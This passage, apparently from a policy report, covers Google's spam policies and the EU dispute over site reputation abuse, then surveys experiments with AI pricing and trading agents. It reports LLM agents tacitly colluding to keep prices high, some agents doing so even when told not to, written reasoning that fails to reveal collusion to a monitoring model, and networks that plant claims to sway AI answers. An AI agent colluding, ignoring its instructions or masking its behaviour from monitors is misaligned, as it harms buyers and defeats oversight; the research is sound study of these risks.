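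The second policy, on scaled content abuse, forbids producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings. It replaced a rule against "automatically-generated content", which, by Google's account, had prohibited automation only when its main purpose was to manipulate rankings. The new rule keeps that test of purpose but applies however the pages are made. Google said it made the change because it could no longer always tell whether poor pages came purely from automation.

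A site owner might have a language model draft 10,000 travel guides and pay people to change a sentence in each. The owner could argue under the old rule that the guides weren't automatic, but that argument is irrelevant under the new one. Neither rule penalizes a weather service that automatically makes a useful page for every town.

The change removes an easy workaround but makes the rule harder to apply. Google has to infer a site owner's purpose from the pages, and an honest owner can't be certain what Google will infer. Somerset's captain had a similar problem when the cricket board punished him for a tactic that no rule forbade, although Google announced its standard in advance.

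The third policy, on site reputation abuse, covers pages that an outside company places on an established site to benefit from that site's ranking. Google's examples include payday loan reviews on an educational site. The first version applied only if the host had little or no involvement in the pages. Google gave site owners two months to remove or block the pages.

### Google's figure of 40%

In an announcement that Nieman Lab quoted, Google predicted that its March 2024 update and its work since 2022 would together reduce "low-quality, unoriginal content" in search results by 40%. When the update finished in April, Google put the reduction at 45%.

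Outsiders can't check either number, because Google did not publish the searches it used, its test for low quality, or how much weight it gave to results that few people scroll down to. It also didn't say how common poor results were to begin with. If 10 of every 100 results had been poor, a 40% cut would leave six, and most people would notice. If only one in 100 had been poor, a person who looks at ten results per search would have seen a poor one in about one of every 10 searches, and would now see one in about one of every 17.

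The figure also covers two years of changes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the three new policies. Google has the best data for such an estimate, and the figure may well be right. But it is a single number from the company that wrote the rules, and it doesn't show how long the improvement lasted.

### A year of searches for product reviews

The best-known outside measurement is *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024). According to Search Engine Roundtable, the researchers ran 7,392 searches for product reviews on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo every two weeks from 26 October 2022 to 19 September 2023, for about 24 rounds. They published their code and data.

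Product reviews attract spam because of affiliate marketing, in which a site earns a commission when a reader buys something through its link to a shop. The site earns it whether or not anyone there has tried the product. Most of the high-ranking reviews used affiliate links, although only a small share of all product reviews on the web do. Pages with more affiliate marketing tended to have simpler text. 404 Media's *Google Search Really Has Gotten Worse, Researchers Find* quotes the study's conclusion that "significant amounts" of the high-ranking reviews were outright spam.

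The study found that Google's ranking updates had only a "temporary positive effect" and that the search engines seemed to be losing to spammers. Yet Google's results seemed somewhat better at the end of the study than at the start, according to Search Engine Land's *New research study asks if Google Search is getting worse*.

Spam updates can each lose most of their effect and still leave readers better off than before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of results are spam. An update cuts this to 12%, and spammers adapt until it is back at 18%. The next update cuts it to 10%, and it climbs to 16%. If Google stopped issuing updates, the improvement would presumably disappear. Google has kept issuing them, and the spam update of August 2026 was its third that year.

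The study can't give a general figure for how long an update helps. It lasted less than a year, so it covers few updates, and it had no group of unaffected pages. Bing is an imperfect comparison because its results change if spammers rewrite their pages to recover on Google, even though a Google update doesn't change how Bing ranks pages. DuckDuckGo adds little because it takes many of its results from Bing.

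Product reviews are also an unusually profitable target for spammers, so the results don't apply to searches in general. An affiliate link doesn't prove that a page is spam, since a careful reviewer can earn commissions too.

Bevendorff and colleagues stopped collecting results before the 2024 policies existed. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) covers a later period, starting in October 2023, in which Google completed three core updates (broad changes to its ranking) and two spam updates. Together, the updates had no large effect on the average quality of the websites in the results. Yet on average, only 36% of the pages that Google returned for a search in October 2023 still appeared in March 2024. A large change in the results after an update is therefore poor evidence that they have improved.

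According to the study, its averages may hide changes in particular kinds of searches. Its measure also scores whole websites, so it can't detect rented pages. A casino page on a university's site would count as a high-quality result, and removing it could lower the average. The study is therefore a poor test of the policy on site reputation abuse, which has caused the most argument.

### Coupon pages on news sites

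A company that wants to rank for "best payday loans" could pay for a placement on a site people already trust instead of spending years building its own. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining site reputation abuse*, cites a marketer's estimate that a placement costs from $600 to more than $2,000, depending on the host. Many news publishers had outside companies run their coupon sections.

Google began enforcing the policy in May 2024. Within a day or so, the coupon sections of CNN, USA Today, Fortune and the Los Angeles Times stopped ranking. Forbes and the Wall Street Journal had blocked theirs in advance. Human reviewers decided which sections violated the policy. A reviewer may consider whether a section matches the rest of the site, who claims to have written it, and whether nearly identical pages exist elsewhere. If the reviewer finds a violation, Google imposes a "manual action", which lowers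 the ranking of that section but not the rest of the site. The site's owner receives a notice and can ask Google to reconsider.

The first version of the policy exempted hosts that were closely involved in the pages. Google then reviewed licensing agreements, part-ownership deals and other arrangements between publishers and their partners. It concluded in *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (November 2024) that "no amount of first-party involvement" changes the nature of such content, and removed the exception. This closed a possible workaround, but a publisher that had carefully supervised its partner's pages could now be breaking a rule it had complied with since March.

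Enforcement reached Europe in January 2025. In Germany, news sites disappeared from the top results for coupon codes, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To German Sites* (2025).

### The publishers' case and Google's

In April 2025, EMMA, which represents European magazine publishers, and three other press associations asked the European Commission to intervene. They complained that Google punished sites for working with outside companies regardless of how good the content was or how closely editors supervised it. Publishers in at least five countries had reported sharp falls in their rankings. The associations said many companies were keeping quiet for fear of retaliation. Their letter mentions severe traffic losses but gives no figures.

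ActMeraki, a Hamburg media company, filed its own complaint that month (Foo, 2025, *Google's spam policy hit by EU antitrust complaint from German media company*). Its lawyer, Thomas Höppner, later argued that Google had introduced its own coupon services just after penalizing rivals. If he is right, Google has a conflict of interest much like that of a stock exchange selling fast access while writing the rules on speed. But this is a claim by the complainants' lawyer, and the policy also applies to subjects such as casinos and weight-loss pills.

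Kirkwood (2025), in *Breaking Down the EU’s Investigation into Google’s Search Policy*, reports a complaint from Richard Reeves, who heads a trade association of online publishers. Reeves said one publisher dropped its coupon suppliers as soon as Google announced the policy and moved the work to its own staff. Google penalized it anyway, and its coupon traffic never recovered. If the account is accurate, Google punished a publisher for doing what the policy seemed to ask. Reeves also said publishers didn't know how many freelancers they could use, because Google counts freelancers as third parties, though Google's guidance says that freelance work alone is not a violation.

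Google defends its policy by arguing that the deals mislead readers, who think they are dealing with a trusted site when they are dealing with a lender that has paid to be there. In *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam*, Google's chief scientist for search, Pandu Nayak, calls the deals a "pay-to-play scheme designed to fool our ranking systems and users". Nayak adds that a German court dismissed a similar claim and found the policy valid, reasonable and consistently applied.

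The publishers' reply, News Media Europe's *Defending news readers from the overreach of Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025), describes a struggling newspaper that sells sponsored space, "attempting to monetise its reputation" to pay for reporting. The two sides therefore largely agree on what publishers sell, but disagree about whether a newspaper that earned its good reputation through journalism may rent it out for other purposes.

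Small independent sites also have a stake in this, because they have no strong reputation to rent out and may lose search rankings to sites that do. PPC Land reported that some of them, having lost traffic to earlier Google updates, resented an investigation that would protect large publishers' revenue. Google says many small creators support its policy. Coupon revenue may well pay for journalism, but some of it would otherwise go to specialist sites that did the work themselves.

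### The investigation and Google's concession

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against Google under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) on 13 November 2025, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments*. The DMA is an EU law that places special duties on the largest online platforms. It requires Google to give businesses fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access to its search engine, and to rank them on the same terms. A breach can cost a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, or 20% if repeated. The Commission hoped to finish within 12 months.

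Google called the investigation misguided. By early May 2026 it had nevertheless offered changes to its spam policy, and the Commission had asked interested parties for comments, according to a Commission document cited in *Google offers changes to spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (Singh, 2026).

Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) announced the result on 28 August. Since 30 August, manual actions under this policy have not affected search results for people searching from the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google may instead treat the affected section as separate from the rest of the site, so that over time it ranks on its own merits. Google still demotes such sections everywhere else. A publisher that disagrees with a decision can still ask Google to reconsider, and eligible sites can then take the dispute to mediation.

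Google also lifted its earlier penalties for searches made in the area. It had never before applied a spam policy differently based on the searcher's location, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Won't Enforce Its Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions In Europe* (2026).

### Demotion and separation

A simple scoring rule shows how demotion and separation differ. Suppose a page's score is its own quality plus its site's reputation. A newspaper has a reputation of 30. A specialist coupon site has a reputation of 5 and a page of quality 55, so that page scores 60. Demotion subtracts 50 points from the score of the newspaper's coupon page. Separation lowers the reputation from 30 to 5 for the newspaper's coupon section only.

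| | Newspaper page of quality 40 | Newspaper page of quality 60 | Specialist page of quality 55 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rule | 70 | 90 | 60 |
| Demotion | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Separation | 45 | 65 | 60 |

Without a rule, the newspaper comes first even when its page is worse. Demotion and separation both correct that. But if the newspaper's page is better, demotion puts a worse page above it, while separation still ranks it first. In *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, Rijo (2026) describes separation as withdrawing a subsidy. In terms of the earlier two-firm example, separation reduces the prize for the tactic but leaves the tactic legal. Google made a similar change with Penguin when it stopped demoting sites for bad links and began ignoring the links.

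Separation is a weaker deterrent, however, because a host that tries to rent out its reputation risks losing only the extra ranking it was never supposed to have. Separation also isn't automatic, and a separated section doesn't immediately lose the benefit of the main site's reputation. Google has given no timetable for either step. If a $2,000 placement earns $500 a week, it pays for itself in four weeks, so renting would be profitable whenever separation took longer than that, even if Google eventually caught every case.

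Google had been separating some sections of sites since at least 2024, alongside its penalties, so the main change in Europe is that it gave up demotion. If separation works quickly and well, European searchers may lose very little.

### The case in December 2026

A Commission spokesman welcomed "the repeal of this policy", which he said had unfairly penalized publishers, according to Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026). Google says it stands by the policy and has changed only its enforcement in Europe. "Repeal" is too strong, since Google can still separate a section from its host and demote it for searchers elsewhere. But European publishers got rid of the penalty they had complained about.

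*Google's Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026), from the American think tank ITIF, presents the change as harm caused by the EU's Digital Markets Act. Nobody has yet published a measurement that supports or refutes this claim.

The Commission said in August that it would monitor how Google applies the new approach. Its 12-month target passed on 13 November, and by early December it appeared not to have fined Google or formally closed the case.

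In a different case, the Commission fined Google €460 million on 23 July 2026 for favouring its own services in search results, such as flight and hotel comparisons, and €430 million for restrictions in its Google Play app store (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). Neither fine concerned the spam policy. In September Google changed its European results again, apparently to comply with the ruling on its own services, and warned that the change made search worse. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google made EU search worse, and announced it*, points out that every figure behind the warning came from Google.

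### A natural experiment with a short window

The August change makes the effect of the penalties easier to measure. People in Ireland and Britain can search for the same coupon code in English, but the penalties now apply only in Britain. A researcher could compare how the results changed in the two countries after 30 August and rate how useful the pages are, for example by checking whether the codes work. German-language searches in Austria and Switzerland offer a second comparison. Google's updates to its spam systems normally reach all these countries, so comparing the changes between countries would remove much of the updates' effect.

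Google's September changes complicate this because they affected only the European side and came roughly nine days later. Coupon searches may have changed less than searches for hotels or flights, but a researcher would have to check.

Collecting reliable results has also become harder. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites press reports that since September Google has been showing social media and forum pages in place of the real results to programs it suspects of tracking rankings. One tracking company found this in 8% of the pages it collected after 13 September, and another, Ahrefs, estimated 5% to 20%, depending on the provider. Anyone relying on such data might think that news sites had dropped in the rankings when the program had only received a false page. Researchers could avoid this by asking volunteers in each country to record what they see in their own browsers, but that is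 slower and more expensive.

### Spam written for AI answers

Google now shows AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, with many of its search results, and offers a conversational version of search called AI Mode. Both draw on web pages, so website owners now compete to appear in them. On 15 May 2026 Google clarified that its spam policies also cover these answers. PPC Land (2026) notes that the clarification added no new rules. The policies' current definition of spam includes attempts to manipulate AI responses in Google's search engine.

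The rule again depends on purpose, but many honest site owners also want AI systems to cite them. A manufacturer that publishes a clear, accurate guide to its product is trying to influence the AI's answer, and so is one that plants the same praise on fifty seemingly unrelated blogs. Google has to tell them apart by looking for deception or by judging how useful the pages are.

*GEOHunter* (2026) maps a network built to influence AI answers and explains how this spam differs from ordinary search spam. Ordinary search spam has to rank well, attract a visitor and then persuade them. Spam aimed at AI answers can work without anyone visiting the page, because the AI system only has to find the claim and repeat it. Agreement among many sources may also make the claim look reliable.

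Most of the measurements that *GEOHunter* reviews start from AI systems' answers, for example by checking how credible the cited sites are or how many cited pages an AI system wrote. This can reveal a bad source, but it may miss a network whose pages each look respectable. *GEOHunter* instead starts from whoever produces the pages. Outsiders also can't rely on traffic toLocate the effects, because a planted page can influence thousands of answers while almost nobody visits it. In the coupon dispute, drops in traffic showed them which sites Google's policy had hit.

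Subjects that little has been written about are probably the most exposed. Other researchers have suggested that AI assistants repeat poor sources partly because they can find nothing better. If only five independent pages discuss a new product, a seller who adds ten more has written two thirds of the pages an AI assistant can find about it.

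## Experiments with AI agents under different market rules

Software already sets many prices in online markets, and AI agents may soon do much of the buying and bargaining too. Researchers can study these agents in ways they can't study baseball teams or trading firms. They can run the same market hundreds of times, change a single rule, or return an agent to an earlier moment and see what it does differently.

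### Pricing programs that stop competing

In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices against each other. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, ran a very similar market before testing rules of their own. Two sellers each offer a product that costs 1 to make and choose its price every period. Sellers who cared only about their own profit in the current period would charge 1.47, the competitive price. A single owner of both products would charge 1.93, the monopoly price.

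Each program keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from every price it could charge, given the prices both sellers charged last time. With 15 possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 15 columns. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries a random one, then updates the estimate for that price based on the resulting profit. It tries random prices less often over time.

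The programs can't communicate, and nobody tells them to cooperate. In 1,000 runs by Johnson and colleagues, the programs still settled on an average price of 1.68, almost halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Economists call this tacit collusion, which means that sellers keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement.

Such prices can last if a price cut starts a price war. Suppose there are 100 potential buyers and both sellers charge the monopoly price. Each seller then earns about 34 per period under the model's demand formula. A seller that cuts its price to 1.66 earns about 41, while its rival's profit drops to 20. If the rival then cuts its price too and both end up at 1.47, each earns 22. The first seller gains 7 once but loses more than 11 in every later period. High prices are then a degraded equilibrium, since neither seller gains by cutting alone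 and buyers pay about 30% more.

The programs may also overprice by mistake. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, cite work by Abada and Lambin which suggests that such programs explore too little to discover that lower prices would be more profitable, and that forcing them to explore brings prices down. A penalty would be the natural repair if programs kept prices high by threatening a price war, but it may not affect a program that has stopped trying other prices.

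These programs learn slowly. Johnson and colleagues treated a run as finished only when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods, which is 274 years for a shop that sets its prices once a day. Software can change prices much faster than that, and Hadfield and Koh cite real-world evidence of collusion from German petrol stations, which began using pricing algorithms in 2017. Still, few shops would want to lose money while a program learns by trial and error.

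### Language models told not to collude

Language models already contain some information about business before an experiment starts. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes an experiment in which Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 periods. They instructed all the agents to maximize long-run profit. One version of the prompt added that the agents should not take actions that undermine profitability, and another added that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Prices rose above the competitive level with both versions, but were much higher with the first.

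The agents kept notes from one period to the next, and those with the first prompt wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether these notes affected prices, the researchers reset finished runs to an earlier point, replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war, and ran the market again. Prices rose, which is good evidence that the notes helped cause the high prices and were not merely correlated with them.

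*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (Riemer, Tosato and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of telling agents not to collude. The experiments used a small version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and, for comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In the table's last column, 0% is the profit sellers make at the competitive price and 100% is the profit at the monopoly price.

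| Model | Instruction | Average price | Extra profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Maximize profit | 1.67 | 44% |
| DeepSeek | Maximize profit and avoid collusion | 1.90 | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | Maximize profit | 1.55 | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | Maximize profit and avoid collusion | 1.47 | 0% |

Riemer and colleagues conclude that tacit collusion persists even among agents told not to collude, but their table supports a narrower claim. The DeepSeek agents raised their prices after the instruction but earned less, and the margin of error is wide enough that they may have made no extra profit. That looks more like bad pricing than collusion, although buyers pay more either way. GPT-5.4 followed the instruction and charged the competitive price.

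So a plain instruction can work with a capable model, at least in this market. But it led the GPT-5.4 agents to give up all their extra profit, so a firm has little reason to include it unless someone requires it and checks.

A regulator would learn more about collusion from the agents' prices than from their reasoning, which may not be a reliable check. Riemer and colleagues altered the DeepSeek model's internal activity to make it compete or collude more, which moved the extra profit from 1% to 78%. Another model read the agents' written reasoning and put the probability of collusion at 32–34% throughout. A panel of seven models did no better. Because the researchers had tampered with the agents, the mismatch between reasoning and behavior may be larger than in an ordinary model. But *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes another experiment in which the model with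 the most faithful reasoning still kept prices above the competitive level.

### Warnings, penalties and a third seller

Garra tested three repairs on agents built on a larger DeepSeek model, running each one seven times. The table shows the results for the prompt that had produced the higher prices in the GPT-4 experiment. The last column gives the price on a scale from competitive (0%) to monopoly (100%).

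| Repair | Average price | Position on the scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.73 | 57% |
| A warning that someone is monitoring the market | 1.58 | 24% |
| Damages deducted from profit | 1.51 | 8% |
| A third seller | 1.33 | Below competitive |

The damages work like an expected fine. A running total records how much each seller has overcharged, and the chance of detection rises with the market price. In each period, the seller loses the total multiplied by that chance. For example, a seller with a total of 20 and a 5% chance of detection loses 1. Nobody told the agents about the rule, so they could learn only from their profits that high prices were no longer worthwhile.

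Fines did much less in Riemer and colleagues' experiment, where a second language model acted as a "warden" and set them. The average price fell only from 1.67 to 1.64, well within the margin of error. The warden was told to fine the firms as little as possible, which makes this a weak test. Yet its fines took about 4% of profit, while Garra's damages took just under 5% by the end. The more important difference may be that Garra's penalty grows predictably with the overcharge. In Joseph Harrington's theory of cartels, which inspired that penalty, a fixed fine doesn't change the price a cartel settles on, but damages that grow with the overcharge do. The two experiments also used different models, so this explanation is only a guess.

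Garra's rule starts from the exact competitive price, which no regulator knows. In a real market, the regulator would have to estimate that price from costs and demand it can't fully observe. If the estimate were too high, sellers could overcharge without penalty, and if it were too low, the rule would punish sellers who hadn't overcharged.

The third seller in Garra's experiment was a simple program that charged random prices around 1.47. Its presence lowers the competitive price to about 1.38, so some of the drop in the agents' prices is ordinary competition for buyers, though the two agents charged even less than 1.38. Riemer and colleagues also added a third seller, in their case another agent, and the extra profit fell from 44% to 15%. When they told the agents to collude, however, three agents did as well as two. Adding sellers may therefore reduce unintended collusion but do little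 when owners want their agents to collude.

A rule-maker might also order a firm to replace an agent that has learned to collude. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports a small pilot with GPT-6-Luna in which three of five markets became collusive. The researchers then copied those three markets and ran each for ten more periods, both with and without replacing one agent. When both agents stayed, prices remained in the collusive range for all 30 periods across the three markets. When one was replaced, prices were in that range for only nine. The new agents opened near the highest price mentioned in the instructions, which was above the monopoly price, so the replacement ended the collusion but left buyers paying more.

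The survey describes a market in which sellers colluded much more when they could send each other messages. Regulatory oversight reduced the collusion, and pressure from an authority figure increased it. Banning messages would probably reduce collusion in such a market, although the programs in Calvano's experiment kept prices high without communicating.

### Showing buyers the cheapest seller

An online platform can change what sellers earn by deciding which products buyers see. Johnson and colleagues first tested a rule that shows buyers only the cheapest product. In theory, competing sellers then cut their prices to cost. If they collude, the price falls only a little, and buyers lose more from having less choice than they gain from the lower price.

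With two learning programs as sellers, the rule's effect depended on how different the products were. When buyers saw the products as noticeably different, the rule cut prices by 7%, but consumer surplus (the value buyers get beyond what they pay) fell by about 7%. When the products were close substitutes, prices fell by 8% and consumer surplus rose by 35%. Johnson and colleagues then tried 10,000 combinations of learning settings, with 70% of buyers seeing only one product. Buyers gained in 13% of the combinations when the products differed and in 83% when they were close substitutes.

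A second rule weakens the threat of a price war. Under this rule, the seller that wins the display keeps it in later periods, as long as it doesn't raise its price and no rival undercuts it by more than a set margin.

Suppose the product costs 1 to make, two sellers collude at 1.90, and the platform picks one of them at random in each period. Each earns 0.90 on half the sales, or 0.45 per sale on average. Under the first rule, a seller that cuts its price wins every buyer, but only until its rival cuts too. Under the second rule with a margin of 0.50, a seller that charges 1.50 loses the display only if its rival charges less than 1.00, which is below cost. It can therefore keep earning 0.50 on every sale, more than the 0.45 it averaged by colluding. Both sellers can work this out, so each wants to cut first, and in the theory competition for the display drives the price down to cost.

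The learning programs responded strongly to this rule, and consumer surplus sometimes rose by more than 75%. In the published version of the study, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) conclude that gains may require rules that depend on past behaviour and treat sellers unequally. This unequal treatment can keep out new sellers. If the seller with the display charges 1.10, a newcomer that can make the product for 0.70 would have to charge less than 0.60 to win the display, and would lose money on every sale. Such a rule might also be hard to defend under equal-treatment duties like those in the EU's Digital Markets Act.

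Platforms have more reason to adopt these rules than stock exchanges had to adopt batch auctions, because some rules that help buyers can also raise the platform's profit, depending on how it charges sellers. But platforms can also harm buyers. Hickok (2024) simulated a platform that used its private information about demand to recommend prices, and found that the recommendations reduced consumer surplus by 31% when sellers used pricing algorithms.

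Garra notes that Banchio and Skrzypacz also found collusion among learning programs in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites the same work as evidence that the auction's format affects whether algorithms collude.

### Agents that trade for real people

The AI company Anthropic has run two trials in which AI agents traded for people, and Chen, Peng and colleagues report some of the results. In Project Deal, versions of Anthropic's model Claude ran a marketplace. On average, the stronger version, Opus, got $3.64 more per item than the weaker one, Haiku. In an extreme case, the same bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.06 and 4.05 on a seven-point scale.

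Rule-makers often learn of a problem from complaints. The crowd in Minneapolis booed when it saw the Pistons holding the ball. But someone whose agent bargains badly sees only a price that looks reasonable, so a market could treat people with weaker agents worse for a long time before anyone objected.

In Project Swap, agents traded books for 201 people. The outcome scored 0.55 out of an attainable 0.89, measured by the participants' own rankings of the books. About 0.29 of the 0.34 shortfall, or 85%, arose because the agents understood people's preferences imprecisely. Better bargaining or better market rules could have recovered at most the remaining 0.05, unless the rules also helped agents learn what participants liked. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) makes the related point that collusion is only one of several obstacles to an efficient market of agents.

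These early marketplaces have rules on registration, how often agents may act, and what happens when a deal fails. But Project Swap kept its rules fixed and Project Deal compared models, so neither result shows what a different rule would have done.

### Paying for reports or for evidence

Chen, Peng and colleagues compared rules in a simulated prediction market, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a forecast. Each simulated world had up to 60 contracts on whether a dataset would be released within 12 days. A monitor looked for evidence, and a reviewer decided at the end whether the event had happened. The researchers wrote down their predictions before running any simulations.

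One choice was how to pay the monitor. When the monitor earned money only for new evidence, the reviewer wrongly settled 0.80 contracts per world. When it earned money for every report, it also posted repeats of old news, and the reviewer wrongly settled 2.22 contracts per world. Mistakes increased in 34 of 40 worlds. The paper acknowledges that this result is largely built in, because in the model the monitor earns money from repeats, which use up the reviewer's time. The result resembles what happened when Google rewarded content farms for publishing more pages.

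The better payment rule also improved the market as a whole less than expected from those numbers. The researchers scored each world by how much trading improved the forecasts, minus half a point for each wrongly settled contract. Avoiding 1.4 wrong settlements should have added about 0.7 points, but the score rose only from 2.62 to 2.71, so the forecasting part must have fallen by about 0.6.

The largest gain came from designing the monitoring, reviewing, market making and trading rule together instead of separately, each with its own goal. This raised the score from 2.62 to 4.69 on the same budget, mostly because the joint design replaced continuous trading with batch auctions. Under the auctions, slow traders went from an average loss of 3.4 to a gain of 9.2. The auctions made no difference in worlds without slow traders, because the fast agents had nobody to beat.

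As evidence became more useful for settling contracts, the benefit of planning evidence and review together shrank from 3.0 points to slightly below zero. The researchers had predicted that the benefit would grow because evidence would reduce the need for review. But a reviewer who prepared for the worst case still benefited from any evidence that turned up, so planning the two together added little.

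The researchers then had two Claude models read invented news for six worlds and forecast the events. Batch auctions improved the overall score again, but slow traders did slightly worse under them this time. The Claude models made more moderate forecasts than the simulated agents, and so no longer traded far ahead of everyone else. They also hardly changed their forecasts when old news was repeated, although the researchers had assumed weaker agents would mistake repeats for new evidence.

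The payment rule still affected how much people gained from having a stronger model. When the monitor earned money only for new evidence, people represented by the stronger model made 12.5 more per episode than those represented by the weaker one. When the monitor earned money for each report, the difference was 2.9, too small to distinguish from zero.

The researchers recorded the Claude models' forecasts once for each set of news and reused them under the different trading rules, so differences in results between rules can't come from random variation in the models' answers. But the models never had a chance to respond to a new trading rule, so the experiment could not have revealed a workaround.

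### How a model nobody uses can change the rules

In all these experiments, the rule-maker faces a fixed set of agents. In *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) instead study what happens when someone releases a new model and the regulator reconsiders its rules.

Suppose Alice and Bob each send an agent to divide 100 between them. The regulator wants the most equal split and can allow or forbid messages between the agents. At first, only one model exists. Then a second one comes out that is good at persuading through messages but otherwise mediocre. Assume only Alice might gain from it, because her agent makes the first offer. The table shows Alice's share and then Bob's.

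| | Alice uses the old model | Alice uses the new model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages allowed | 50 and 50 | 60 and 40 |
| Messages forbidden | 54 and 46 | 51 and 49 |

Before the release, the regulator allows messages, because 50–50 is more equal than 54–46. Afterwards, Alice would switch to the new model if messages were still allowed, and the split would be 60–40. If the regulator forbids messages, she does better with the old model, and the split is 54–46. The regulator therefore forbids them, and Alice gets 54 instead of 50, although nobody uses the new model.

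Shapira and colleagues call this the "Poisoned Apple" effect. In their own example, Alice's payoff rises from 0.49 to 0.52 and Bob's falls from 0.50 to 0.46. The regulator makes no mistake in either example. In the earlier one, Bob would have received only 40 if the regulator had kept the old rule.

To see how often this happens, they used records of about 80,000 games of bargaining, trade and persuasion between 13 language models. For every possible set of available models, they worked out which models Alice and Bob would choose and which rule the regulator would prefer, then added one more model and repeated the calculation. Many of these additions helped one side and hurt the other. In up to about 30% of those cases, the regulator had changed the rule and neither side used the new model.

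The effect became more common when Shapira and colleagues let the regulator ban one model, which could be the new one. In bargaining games where the regulator aimed for fairness, the effect appeared in 41% of the cases, up from 25% without the power to ban.

The game above suggests one way this can happen. With one ban available, the regulator bans the persuasive model, allows messages and keeps the 50–50 split. If a second persuasive model comes out, the regulator can't ban both, so it forbids messages and Alice gets 54. Without the power to ban, it would already have forbidden messages after the first model, and the second model would have changed nothing. In the study, the effect eventually became less common as the number of permitted bans grew.

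"Manipulation" may be too strong a word for these results. The study tests every possible release, whether or not a developer would choose to make it. To change the regulator's choice of rule on purpose, a developer would have to predict how its model performs under each rule and how the regulator would respond. The differences can also be tiny. In the study's example, the regulator switches rules to get a fairness score of 0.990 instead of 0.976, a difference that a real regulator might not be able to measure.

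The frequencies are also hard to apply elsewhere. The calculation covers more than 50,000 releases for each type of game and objective, but they are all combinations of the same 13 older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A more robust finding is that 43% to 53% of releases left the regulator with a rule that was no longer the best. A regulator may have to recheck its rules often, even if nobody is trying to manipulate it.

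### Small markets and old models

Most of the pricing experiments have two sellers, a fixed cost and stable demand. Critics say this makes collusion too easy, because real markets have more sellers and changing conditions. Riemer and colleagues reply that real markets also have features that help sellers coordinate, such as predictable seasons and familiar rivals. When they made demand fluctuate at random, collusion was about as strong as it was with stable demand. Their reply is reasonable, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be with fifty sellers.

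The choice of model matters at least as much. The same instruction made a small DeepSeek model charge more and GPT-5.4 charge the competitive price. This is a clear example of what Hadfield and Koh warned about in 2025, that findings about current agents might not hold for later ones. Newer models are not necessarily safer, because a more capable agent may also be better at colluding when its owner wants it to.

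The agents also have very few ways to respond to a repair. In the pricing markets, they can only set a price. A real seller competing for the display that a platform gives to the lowest price could cut its price and add a delivery fee, or sell a smaller package. The agents can't do either, so their markets, like the laboratory markets with human traders, can't show how long a repair would last.

Experiments with two sellers also can't show what happens when thousands of firms rely on the same model. If that model misreads the news, the firms could all raise prices or sell shares at the same moment. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* points out that no single firm's records would reveal this pattern. Few studies have yet observed agents trading with one another in a live market.

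## What regulators propose for AI agents, and where the comparison fails

Regulators have to make rules for AI agents with hardly any evidence from live markets. In *Agents of change* (2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, says that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, and that shoppers' agents mostly recommend products and leave the purchase to a person. She thinks trading could change quickly, and technology firms are already working on agents that complete purchases.

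Baseball banned the infield shift after it had spread for about a decade. Regulators of AI agents could act before a bad pattern spreads, but they would have to guess which patterns to prevent. By early December 2026 they had produced more speeches and plans than binding rules.

### Laws on pricing algorithms

California's AB 325, binding since 1 January 2026, forbids companies to use or distribute a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade. The term covers any method that two or more companies use and that draws on competitors' data to recommend or influence a price. The law also bars users and distributors of such a method from coercing others into adopting its recommended price.

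Suppose ten hotels send their booking data to one software company, which recommends a price to each. If each hotel has agreed with the company to follow its recommendations, the law applies even if the hotels never spoke to one another. A plaintiff also doesn't have to allege facts that tend to rule out the possibility that the hotels decided independently, which makes a case easier to start.

This law probably would not cover the learning programs in Calvano's experiment. Each seller had its own program, which responded to the other's prices without any agreement between them. Two sellers who bought the same program would come closer to breaking the law, but a court would still have to find an agreement or coercion. New York went further for rented homes in December 2025. A landlord there who knowingly sets rents on the advice of software that coordinates between landlords now counts as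 having agreed not to compete.

Officials have known for years about the harder case, in which self-learning algorithms might collude without anyone programming them to. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, discussed it in 2017, as McCormick and White (2026) recall in *The robots are coming and inventing cartels*.

In Britain, general laws already cover agents that act for consumers. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), published on 30 October, is a joint statement by the regulators for competition, financial conduct, data protection and communications. It explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents and describes the regulators' current work, but creates no new binding rules.

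### Forums, speeches and drafts

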